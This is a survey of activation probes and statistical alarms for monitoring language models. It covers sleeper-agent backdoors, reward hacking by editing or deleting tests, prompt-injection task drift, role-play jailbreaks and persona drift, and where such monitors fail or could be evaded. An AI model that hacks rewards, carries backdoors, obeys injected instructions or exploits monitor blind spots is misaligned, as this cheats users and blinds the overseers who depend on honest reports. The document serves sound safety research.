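The first probe was trained on two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentioned a year or contained code. The researchers subtracted the "yes" text's activations from the "no" text's, at the last token in a middle layer, to get the probe's direction. They then ran new prompts through the model and scored each at its last token, before the model had written any answer. The probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes made from similar questions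 about helpfulness or danger also had AUROCs above 99%, and the same method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, including agents that insulted the user.

Because the method was so crude, Anthropic ran several controls. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. On the sleeper agent, probes built from questions on unrelated subjects with an obvious true answer worked nearly as well as those built from questions about danger, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one, so the trigger must have changed the activations greatly. About 45% of the way through the model, the direction along which coding prompts varied most was the one that separated 2023 from 2024. Non-coding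 prompts from the two years hardly differed along that direction, which suggests that it reflected the coming misbehaviour and not simply the year.

Anthropic warned that the training used to plant the backdoor may have made the signal so strong, and that a model which became deceptive on its own might not have such a signal. The result shows that a probe can sometimes detect a behaviour absent from its training examples. But many arbitrary directions can also pick up the signal, so the result is a poor test of how well the yes/no questions capture deception.

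### Conversations where a lot is at stake

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, rather than behaviour that researchers had planted in the model. The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B.

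OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on telltale words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed examples that GPT-4o rated as borderline and those that a simple word-counting classifier could recognise by words such as "minor". In one of the remaining low-stakes messages, the writer rages about a group that can't decide where to have dinner, so an angry tone alone isn't a reliable sign of high stakes.

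The tests used six existing datasets, including medical records, mental-health conversations and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Five consisted of naturally occurring text. GPT-4o labelled these examples too, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels.

The best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on these tests. Attention probes and probes that average over tokens did best, while probes that read only the last token did consistently badly. The researchers also had other language models judge each conversation. The probes matched medium-sized models of around 8 to 12 billion parameters while using about a millionth of the computation. That figure assumes that the operator is already running the monitored model, so its activations require no extra computation.

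At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If 1% of a service's conversations were high-stakes, about 70% of the probe's alarms would be false. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither kind of monitor should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first filter. In their tests, the probe scored every conversation, a language model also scored the most uncertain cases, and the two scores were averaged for those. Sending 40% of conversations to a trained 8-billion-parameter monitor worked as well as sending all of them. Combining the two can help even when the language model is weaker than the probe, which suggests that they make different mistakes. The abstract of *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, likewise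 reports that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. But McKenzie and colleagues counted the conversations nearest the median score as uncertain, which makes sense in their test sets because half the conversations were high-stakes. On a service where only 1% are high-stakes, the uncertain cases would be near the top of the ranking, so an operator would have to select them differently.

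Hand-written prompts exposed some weaknesses. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also fail to flag praise for "responsible money laundering", or a request for a Barcelona itinerary followed by one for advice on harassing people. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the kind of conversation being monitored noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed even the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

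### Asking the model a question first

A plain probe uses a model's activations on a passage as they are. Tillman and Mossing used activations from GPT-4o to compare plain probes with two ways of making the relevant information easier to find. A prompted probe adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and uses the activations at the end of that question. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe converts each token's activations into named features, takes each feature's highest value in the passage, and runs logistic regression on the 1,000 features that differ most between the two labelled groups.

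They trained the probes on four tasks:

- detecting harassment in passages labelled by experts
- detecting violence in the same passages
- telling GPT-4o's correct answers to obscure factual questions from its wrong ones
- telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones

The baseline was GPT-4o's own yes-or-no answer to the same question, without a probe.

Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples. With plenty of examples, SAE probes did about as well as prompted probes, except on film reviews, where taking the maximum over tokens seemed mostly to add noise. With enough training data, every kind of probe could outperform GPT-4o's own answer. The advantage was largest for wrong factual answers, where a model asked to check its own work tended to miss errors that a probe could detect from the model's activations.

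The probes' performance differed more when the test data was unlike the training data. Tillman and Mossing trained some probes only on English passages and tested them in other languages. Prompted probes still worked well, while SAE probes did worse than their English results suggested. An operator whose users may switch language therefore has a reason to prefer the prompted probe, even though both may perform equally well on English text.

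The extra question requires additional computation because the model has to process the passage again. Putting the question after the passage rather than before it reduces this computation, since the model can process the passage once and then answer several questions about it. The question might also prompt a model to hide its behaviour if training had given it a reason to, a risk that a plain probe avoids. Tillman and Mossing saw no sign of this in GPT-4o, but they hadn't trained a model to deceive its monitor.

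Their results seem to conflict with those of McKenzie and colleagues. In the GPT-4o tests, averaging activations over all tokens worked much worse than reading the last one, and probes beat prompting without any special help. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference in how probes compared with prompting partly to their own more carefully tuned prompts, and partly to having trained on synthetic text and tested on real text, whereas the GPT-4o probes were trained on real examples much like the test ones. The disagreement about tokens may come from differences in the tasks or in the layers used, which were about 39% of the way through Llama and 75% of the way through GPT-4o. A method that works for one model and task may therefore fail for another. Tillman and Mossing also report that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly beat their best probes,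 so the case for probes is strongest when no one plans to train a dedicated model for the task.

### Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might delete the test that its program fails. By 2026 several groups had built probes to detect reward hacking, and the groups differed most in how they labelled their examples.

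Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, labelled examples by which model had produced them. They made two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B. One version had trained on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. Their monitor passes each token's activations through an SAE, reduces the features with principal component analysis (PCA), and uses logistic regression to estimate the probability $p_{t,\ell}$ that token $t$ at layer $\ell$ came from the hacking version. The score for a whole answer is the average over its $T$ tokens and the model's last four layers:

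$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_{t,\ell}$$

An answer counts as a hack if the average is at least 0.5. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 at one layer, that layer's score is 0.6.

To test the monitor on models it hadn't seen, the researchers trained further versions on mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples showed reward hacking. The average score generally rose with the proportion of hacking examples, though it levelled off for Qwen. They then compared the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers using the F1 score, which is

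$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hacks caught}}{2 \times \text{hacks caught} + \text{false alarms} + \text{hacks missed}}$$

On the mixed versions, F1 ranged from 0.76, for the Llama version with 5% hacking examples, to 0.946, for the one with 50%.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each version hacked. If GPT-4o labelled 90 of 100 answers as hacks, a monitor that flagged all 100 would have an F1 of about 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 100%. The training labels were also imprecise, because every token from the hacking version counted as a hack, including tokens in honest answers. Models trained on different texts may also write answers that differ in length, tone or formatting, so the probe could have learned to detect which texts a model was trained on as well as whether it was cheating.

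In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by labelling the behaviour of a single model. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems, each with up to three rounds of writing and testing code. In some attempts, the model could edit the tests. GPT-5.4 judged most attempts from the final code, the changes to the tests and the results, and a simple rule labelled the rest as honest. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with an earlier set of labels on 95.9% of the attempts it checked.

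In these experiments, the monitors' performance depended heavily on whether the label recorded an attempt to cheat or a successful cheat. Suppose a model deletes one failing test, but its program still fails another. A label that requires success groups this attempt with honest work. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained on successful cheats detected successful cheats well, with AUROCs from 0.882 to 0.987. The same monitors scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at ranking all attempts above honest work, where a score below 0.5 means that attempts mostly looked less suspicious than honest work. Training on attempts raised the range to 0.962–0.998.

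Each of these AUROCs compares attempts at the same problem and then averages over problems, so a monitor can't score higher by recognising problems that are easy to cheat on. The most accurate version combined activations with simple features of the finished files, and reached 0.997 while adding 8 milliseconds. It also beat probes that require a second run of the model, in which it is asked whether it had answered truthfully. But among the cheating attempts where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% involved changing them. A program that checked whether the test file had changed would also catch nearly all of those, though it would flag honest edits as well. A high score on problems with editable tests is therefore weaker evidence for activation monitoring than the same score on problems with locked tests.

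Jiang and colleagues also used their monitor to penalise cheating during further training. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor still detected cheating accurately as the model changed.

Researchers have also looked for such a signal outside small, specially trained models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes reward hacking in three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for studying the insides of models, found a direction by difference of means from simple synthetic examples of code, then searched ordinary internet text for passages that scored highly along it. One was about computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in real use, which suggests that the direction relates to gaming a measure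 in general and not only in code.

Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the monitored model's written reasoning. Across three benchmarks, it found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Its definition of hacking covers much more than deleting a test, with examples that include recalling a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests. When at least half of all runs count as hacks, a monitor that flags every run is right at least half the time, so the false-positive rate on honest runs matters more than the number of hacks caught.

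### Reading many layers and tokens at once

Most of the probes described so far read one layer, and no choice of layer is safe in general. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), a study of three models that handle several kinds of input besides text, the best layer for a probe was 29% of the way through one model, 81% through another and at the end of the third. The final layer is a common default, but *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the residual stream there was usually not the best place to probe, based on more than 144,000 tests. In language models, probing one fixed location about 60% of the way through gave, on average, 86% of the improvement possible from using the best location for each task.

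*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca et al., 2025) found the same variation in detecting hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements. For one set of questions about films, the best layer was near the middle of Llama and Mistral but near the end of Qwen. The best token was near the beginning of Mistral's answers and at the end of the other two models' answers. Probing either of the other models at Mistral's best location lowered the AUROC by about 7 points out of 100.

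They therefore built a detector, ACT-ViT, that reads every layer and every token of the answer. The activations form a three-dimensional block, or tensor, with one axis for layers, one for tokens and one for the numbers in each vector. They noticed that a colour photograph has the same form, with rows, columns and three colour values at each point, so they could borrow a network designed for images. For a model with 50 layers and an answer of 512 tokens, the block takes up about 0.2 gigabytes, so ACT-ViT first shrinks it:

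1. Divide the layers into eight groups and keep the highest value of each activation within each group.
2. Cut or extend the answer to 100 tokens.
3. Convert each vector to a common, shorter length, using a separate conversion for each language model.
4. Pass the result to the image network, which is free to look for patterns anywhere in the block.

The experiments covered 15 pairs of model and dataset, from three language models and five datasets. For each pair, the table compares a detector with the best probe that read a single layer and token. The averages are calculated from the AUROCs reported for each pair, on a scale of 100.

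| Detector | Training data | Average difference from the best probe | Pairs where it did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-ViT | All 15 pairs | +2.8 | 14 |
| ACT-ViT | One pair at a time | +1.7 | 11 |
| Ordinary network reading the same block | One pair at a time | −3.5 | 1 |

The middle row is the fairest measure of what extra layers and tokens add, because each single probe also learned from one pair at a time. The gain is small on average but varies a lot. ACT-ViT gained 7.5 points on one set of questions with Qwen, but did slightly worse than the best probe on four pairs. The bottom row shows that access to more activations can hurt. An ordinary network has to learn from scratch which of more than three million numbers matter, while the image network is designed on the assumption that neighbouring layers and tokens are related.

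Bar-Shalom and colleagues also trained ACT-ViT on two of the language models together, froze the image network, and fitted only the conversion in step 3 for the third model. The resulting detector beat the best alternative on 13 of the 15 pairs. An operator who replaces one model with another could therefore keep most of the detector, but would still need labelled answers to fit the new conversion.

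Other designs try to get the benefit while storing less data. The network in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) processes all the layers but only one token at a time. *ActMap* (2026) shrinks the activations to a 96-kilobyte map, compared with 6.25 megabytes for one ACT-ViT input. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, summarise nine middle layers by their peak values, their spread over tokens and the changes between layers. They then keep only the main patterns, using a method similar to PCA but with separate directions for layers and for activations, which leaves 896 numbers per answer. Only the final classifier needs labels.

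Sharma and colleagues also describe a mistake that can make any of these detectors look better than it is. They had each model answer every question ten times. If a researcher splits these answers randomly into training and test data, the same question appears in both, and a detector can succeed by memorising which questions the model usually gets wrong. Even with separate questions, a detector might learn to recognise hard questions without learning to tell a wrong answer from a right one. To check for this, they also compare right and wrong answers to the same question, where a detector that only recognises hard questions scores 50%.

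The case for reading several layers is therefore strongest when nobody knows in advance which layer will be informative. Jiang and colleagues found something similar with much simpler methods. They trained 88 linear probes on 22 layers, tried combining between 6 and 88 of them, and got the best results on held-out training problems by adding the scores of all 88.

### Changes nobody labelled

A probe learns only the distinction in its labels, no matter how many layers it reads. In the two-dimensional example, logistic regression subtracted the second number from the first. It therefore gives an activation vector of (40, 41) a score of −1, the same as the harmless texts, although no training example contained a number above 7. A detector based on distance from the trusted set would flag this vector. In a real model, 20 linear probes on one layer measure at most 20 directions and miss changes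 orthogonal to all of them.

A probe may still detect something related to its labels, as the sleeper-agent probe did, but this is hard to predict. The monitors trained on successful cheating did badly on unsuccessful cheating, even though the two are closely related. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem for deception. Their best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, but they made that choice after seeing the results. Experiments with synthetic data suggest that an operator who knew the kind of deception in advance could achieve a similar gain.

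Adding more probes covers more concepts, but each probe then needs a stricter threshold because of multiple comparisons. To keep the total false-positive rate near 1% with 20 probes, an operator can allow each one only about 0.05%, and a probe that catches 43% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate would catch fewer at 0.05%. McKenzie and colleagues point out that someone also has to choose which concepts to monitor and collect training data for each one, and that any overlooked concept becomes a blind spot.

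## Tracking change over time, within a conversation and between model versions

A probe scores each activation vector by itself, so its score can change because of things other than the state it is meant to detect, such as the user's choice of task. If a monitor stores an earlier reading from the same conversation, it can subtract that reading and examine only what has changed since.

### Before and after reading a document

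In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used such a subtraction to detect prompt injections. They call it task drift when, for example, a user asks only for a summary but an instruction hidden in an email leads the assistant to forward the user's contacts.

Their monitor records activations at the last token of the input twice, once when the model has read only the user's request and once when it has also read the outside text. Both inputs end by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The model never writes the list, because the question serves only to bring the relevant information into the last token's activations. (In a preliminary test on one model, single-layer probes worked just as well without it.) The monitor then computes

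$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell(\text{request and text}) - \mathbf{h}_\ell(\text{request})$$

at a chosen layer $\ell$ and passes the difference to a logistic regression probe, which has learned from labelled examples of clean and poisoned text.

A small example shows why subtracting the first reading from the second might help. Suppose an activation is usually 1 when the user wants a translation and 4 when the user wants a summary, and that a clean document raises it by 0.2 and a poisoned one by 2. The second reading is then 4.2 for a clean document to be summarized and only 3 for a poisoned document to be translated. No threshold on the second reading can therefore separate clean documents from poisoned ones, but any threshold between 0.2 and 2 on the difference can.

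Abdelnabi and colleagues built their data by inserting instructions into encyclopedia paragraphs. The probes' training examples contained only harmless instructions, such as trivia questions, while the test examples also included jailbreaks, malicious requests and programming tasks. On six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, probes on layer 15 had AUROCs of at least 0.989. Probes on the first layer reached only 0.62 to 0.83.

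One control tested whether the probe was only detecting questions in the text. The clean documents contained a question naturally in the prose, along the lines of "you may be wondering what the capital of France is", and the poisoned ones told the model to answer the same question. On the smallest model, probes on two early layers did little better than guessing, but those on three later layers still scored at least 0.989.

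The signal was about equally strong whether or not the model followed the injected instruction. An alarm therefore indicates that the model has registered an instruction in the outside text, but doesn't show that it has abandoned the user's task. The signal also depends on more than the wording of the text. When the researchers had a model summarise old chat conversations, which are full of instructions, a stronger warning to ignore those instructions lowered the signal to the level of clean text.

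A harder test used about 13,000 examples that Microsoft hasn't published, including documents of over 10,000 tokens, several languages and very subtle injections. The AUROC fell to 0.934, and retraining on similar examples raised it to 0.989. The researchers tried only two hand-written ways of evading the monitor, and neither worked. They also included the monitor among the targets of LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack such defences.

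Later work on layerwise fingerprinting addressed the same problem without labelled attacks, by taking differences between layers instead of between two moments. The two teams used different data, so their results can't show which kind of difference works better.

### The Assistant Axis

The arrival of a document gives the monitor an obvious moment for its second reading. A long conversation may change with no such moment, and following it requires a quantity to measure at every turn. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, derived one that indicates how far a chat model has moved from its usual helpful character. They worked with three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

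1. List 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost, and write five prompts that tell the model to play each one.
2. Ask the model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role. Collect another 1,200 answers from the model in its default character.
3. Discard answers in which the model doesn't play the role, as judged by another language model.
4. Average the residual stream at a middle layer over all tokens of the remaining answers, to get a vector for each role. Roles that the model played both fully and half-heartedly get two vectors.
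5. Run principal component analysis (PCA) on the vectors.

The first component had bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. Roles had very similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default character was almost at the consultants' end of this component, but nearer the middle of the other leading components.

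PCA suggested the axis, but Lu and colleagues defined it as the average activation vector in the default character minus the average over fully played roles. They recommend this difference of means because PCA's first component might capture something else in another model. To find a reply's position on the axis, they average the activations over its tokens and project the result onto that direction.

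Three other language models played users in a test of how the position changes during conversations. Each tested model had 100 conversations per subject with each simulated user, covering four subjects and running up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their default character when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

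Lu and colleagues found that a reply's position depended mostly on the message just before it, even though the curves look like gradual drift. A summary of that message's meaning accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A falling curve may therefore largely reflect the user's messages becoming more personal. The movement was also reversible. In one conversation where Qwen played a broker of insider information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its usual range. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

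Distance from the default character along this axis is only a moderate indicator of harm. In one test, researchers gave Qwen a role, asked an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The first reply's position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful replies to the request. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, so an alarm based on this axis alone would flag both, even though the demons gave harmful replies more often.

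### Limiting movement along the axis

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis influences behaviour, by preventing activations from moving too far along it. They call this activation capping. With $\mathbf{v}$ for the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ for the lowest position allowed, each chosen layer replaces its activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ as follows:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \tau,\ 0)$$

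If the lower limit is 5 and the vector's position is 2, the formula adds 3 units of $\mathbf{v}$ to bring it to 5. It leaves a vector at 7 unchanged. The limit that worked best was close to the Assistant's own average position, so capping probably adjusts many ordinary replies as well as extreme ones.

Capping activations in eight late layers of Qwen, or sixteen of Llama, reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Without capping, those jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time on the three models, so a reduction of that size would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

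The researchers also replayed several drifting conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind. The original model endorsed this, while the capped model treated it as a sign of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

These results all come from simulated conversations with models smaller than the leading commercial ones. Lu and colleagues suggest using the axis to monitor deployed models live, but only as future work, and no one seems to have published a test of that use since. They did not set an alarm threshold or measure a false-positive rate.

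Their finding that coding keeps a model in character may also not hold in long sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied coding sessions much longer than 15 turns, including one of 1,242. It put test questions to a model at 12 points and had another model judge how much the answers sounded like an assistant. Drift away from the assistant character was common among the 23 models it compared, though its size varied greatly. Because *ContextEcho* judged replies and didn't read activations, it can't show whether the Assistant Axis would have revealed the change.

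### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

A score for every turn still leaves the question of when to raise an alarm. A strict threshold on single scores misses a small but lasting change, and an average over the whole conversation dilutes a late change with the normal turns before it. CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

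Here $x_t$ is the score at turn $t$, with higher values more suspicious, and $k$ is an allowance subtracted at each turn so that normal scores lower the total, $S_t$. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a change from turn 5 onwards raises the mean to 1. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$, CUSUM might run like this:

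| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The alarm comes at turn 10, although no single score reached 2. The reset at zero keeps a long normal stretch from building up a large negative total that later evidence would first have to cancel.

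The allowance of 0.5 comes from the best quantity to add at each step, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the reading is after the change than before it. For these two bell curves, that logarithm is exactly $x_t - 0.5$. An operator watching for an unknown fault can't calculate it for real activations, because that requires knowing what they look like after the change.

### Detection delay and false alarms

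Detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm. In the example, the change came at turn 5 and the alarm at turn 10, so the delay was five turns. AUROC doesn't measure this delay because it doesn't depend on the order in which the scores occur.

Raising $h$ reduces false alarms faster than it lengthens the delay in catching a change. For the example, a standard approximation gives an average of about 340 normal turns before a false alarm when $h$ is 4, and about 8 turns to catch the change. When $h$ is 8, these rise to about 19,000 and 16, so false alarms become more than fifty times rarer while the delay doubles. This advantage depends on independent scores, however. If a conversation moves to an unusual but harmless subject and stays there for ten turns, the total keeps rising just as it would after a real fault.

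There is also a limit to how fast any detector can be. When false alarms are rare, the mathematician Gary Lorden's result from 1971 puts the minimum average delay at about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where $\gamma$ is the average number of readings between false alarms and $D$ is the average evidence that each reading provides after the change, measured by the logarithm described above.

### How quickly a monitor can detect a hallucination

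*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to detecting when a model starts to make something up. The test set was 2,700 generated texts, and human annotators had marked at least one passage as hallucinated in 943 of them. These passages lasted about 11 tokens on average, so an alarm has to come quickly to be useful.

Itkin's monitors did not read activations. They described each token by 33 numbers, which came from statistics of the text, estimates of whether one statement supports or contradicts another, and the probabilities that the generating model gave its tokens. Itkin estimated $D$ at about 3.5 for these numbers. Allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Real detectors were much slower:

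| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM assuming bell curves | about 41 tokens | – |
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Learned CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The first version assumed that each of the 33 numbers followed its own bell curve, independent of the others. Itkin attributes this version's slowness to that assumption, which made it add up the wrong quantity, and reports that extra features made it worse. The learned version instead uses a recurrent network, which processes the tokens in order, carries a summary forward, and estimates how likely each token is to be hallucinated. CUSUM then adds up these estimates.

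The learned version detected onsets fastest but caught the fewest. A detector can appear fast just because it catches only the obvious cases. When Itkin counted each missed onset as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

The texts were about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means more than one per faithful text on average. To flag only one faithful text in a hundred, an operator could allow about one false alarm per 12,000 tokens and would catch even fewer onsets.

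Itkin also broke down the learned version's advantage over the linear classifier. Better scores for each token cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding the scores up with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. The remaining 1.9 tokens came from the network's use of earlier tokens, but this gain could be due to chance. For someone building an activation monitor, this suggests improving the probe before refining the alarm rule. Itkin mentions probes on internal states as a possible source of clearer signals but did not test them.

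### Alarm rules that failed on other models

An operator who has tuned an alarm on one model would like to reuse it on the next. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether this works in conversations of 100 turns. The user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked about the current state at every turn. A program computed the correct answers. The monitored signals came from the model's replies, not its activations, and included accuracy, the coherence of the reasoning, and how similar repeated replies were to each other.

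When the models could see the whole conversation, they answered about 60% of the questions correctly during turns 1 to 5 but only about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never got harder. Accuracy began to fall almost immediately, so there was no period of normal performance to use as a reference. Şenol therefore tested the alarm rules in a second version that replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state. Accuracy then stayed high until the questions became harder at scheduled turns.

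Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. CUSUM on accuracy detected the scheduled change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on coherence raised an alarm in more of these conversations, 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of the 12 Llama conversations without a change and 3 of the 12 with Gemma.

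The rules failed partly because they averaged 20 turns at a time and then skipped the first 20 averages. They couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, by which time some changes had already happened. Şenol later built a faster CUSUM. On GPT-4o-mini, it detected 13 of 18 changes with no false alarms in the 12 unchanged conversations. On Llama, with the same threshold, it detected 14 but gave 3 false alarms. It also relied on accuracy, so it needed the correct answers, which operators rarely have.

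The signals that don't need correct answers had a more basic weakness, because a model's replies can become more consistent as they become less accurate. With the full history in view, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08 over the conversation, while the similarity of its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Once the model had the warehouse's stock level wrong, it could reason from that error coherently and repeatedly. A monitor that treats erratic replies as the sign of failure would have scored this as an improvement.

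Şenol's experiment doesn't show whether activation monitors would transfer better, but there are reasons to doubt it. A direction found in one model has no meaning in a separately trained one, which is why Lu and colleagues had to derive the Assistant Axis anew for each model. Rescaling every score against the new model's own trusted set only partly helps, because the same score may accompany failure in one model but not in another. Xie recommends basing statistical monitoring first on the visible record of an interaction, because internal representations are model-specific and often unavailable, though Şenol's results suggest that visible signals need recalibrating too.

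Combining conversations may improve detection more than refining the detection rule. In Şenol's simulations, monitoring a single conversation reliably detected only very large falls in accuracy, of about 0.5. Averaging six conversations at each turn reduced the smallest reliably detectable fall to 0.2, and averaging eighteen reduced it to 0.1. Because this method tests a batch of conversations over time, it suits faults that affect many users at once but would miss a fault that develops in a single chat.

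### Following a model through training

When training changes a model's weights, researchers can measure how far the model has moved along a known direction, much as with the Assistant Axis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several such methods. In one, Nghiem and colleagues used directions associated with character traits to tell harmful from harmless additional training, and did so almost perfectly on three kinds of training data they hadn't used to build the monitor. But the internal measure gave little advance warning, because it showed significant movement at about the same point in training as the model's replies became measurably worse.

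Trait directions have to be chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers thousands of directions without anyone naming the change to look for, but a separate SAE for each version would produce features that don't correspond. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore trained one SAE on a mixture of activations from every version and then used it unchanged to encode each of them. Feature 4,974, for example, is then the same direction throughout. They measured the drift of feature $f$ as

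$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

where $\bar{a}_f(0)$ is the feature's average value over a set of prompts in the original model and $\bar{a}_f(T)$ is its average in the final one. If a feature has values of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2 on four prompts at the start and 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 at the end, its average goes from 0.1 to 0.2 and its drift is 0.1.

Du and colleagues followed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, through 13 checkpoints saved while reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving mathematical problems. Most of the change was in about ten features and built up gradually. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, close to the output. The features that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic signs, formatting and the start of a new step, while those that weakened related more to the problem's content.

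This matched the change in the model's answers. Training made the model much more likely to present a correct answer in the required format, but improved its ability to reach the answer much less. When the researchers added the strengthened directions to the original model's activations, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. At least in this case, then, the directions affect the behaviour that training changed.

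### What a fixed dictionary can miss

Averaging over prompts can hide a serious change. Suppose a feature contributes to refusals and has a value of 1 on ten dangerous requests and 0 on ten harmless ones. After an update, the values are reversed. The average is still 0.5, so the measured drift is zero. Du and colleagues also track how often a feature is active, but that stays at 50%. Comparing the two versions prompt by prompt would show a difference of 1 on every request.

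The dictionary may also miss a change. An SAE reconstructs activations only approximately, and the drift formula excludes whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training the SAE on all the versions together makes it more likely that a new feature gets its own direction, but doesn't guarantee it. If a feature appears only in the last of 13 equally represented checkpoints, at most about 8% of the training examples can contain it, and SAEs are poor at finding rare features.

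The problem is worse for an operator who receives a new version after training the SAE. The old dictionary has no direction for anything new, so the new information is either spread across existing features or left in the reconstruction error. Retraining the SAE on activations from both the old and new versions addresses this, but it changes the features, so the operator has to encode all the earlier versions again before comparing them. Keeping the old SAE and recording its reconstruction error for each version takes less compute. A rise in the error would show that something has changed that the dictionary can't represent, but wouldn't identify the change.

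Such cases may be uncommon. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Galichin and colleagues, who found that additional training changes how strongly a model uses its existing features and does not create new ones. An existing dictionary would then cover most changes from that kind of training, but it could still miss a change in how features combine. Du and colleagues identified a small group of features that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing them greatly reduced its accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the improvement from training. This suggests that the improvement also depended on computations that a list of average feature values doesn't describe.

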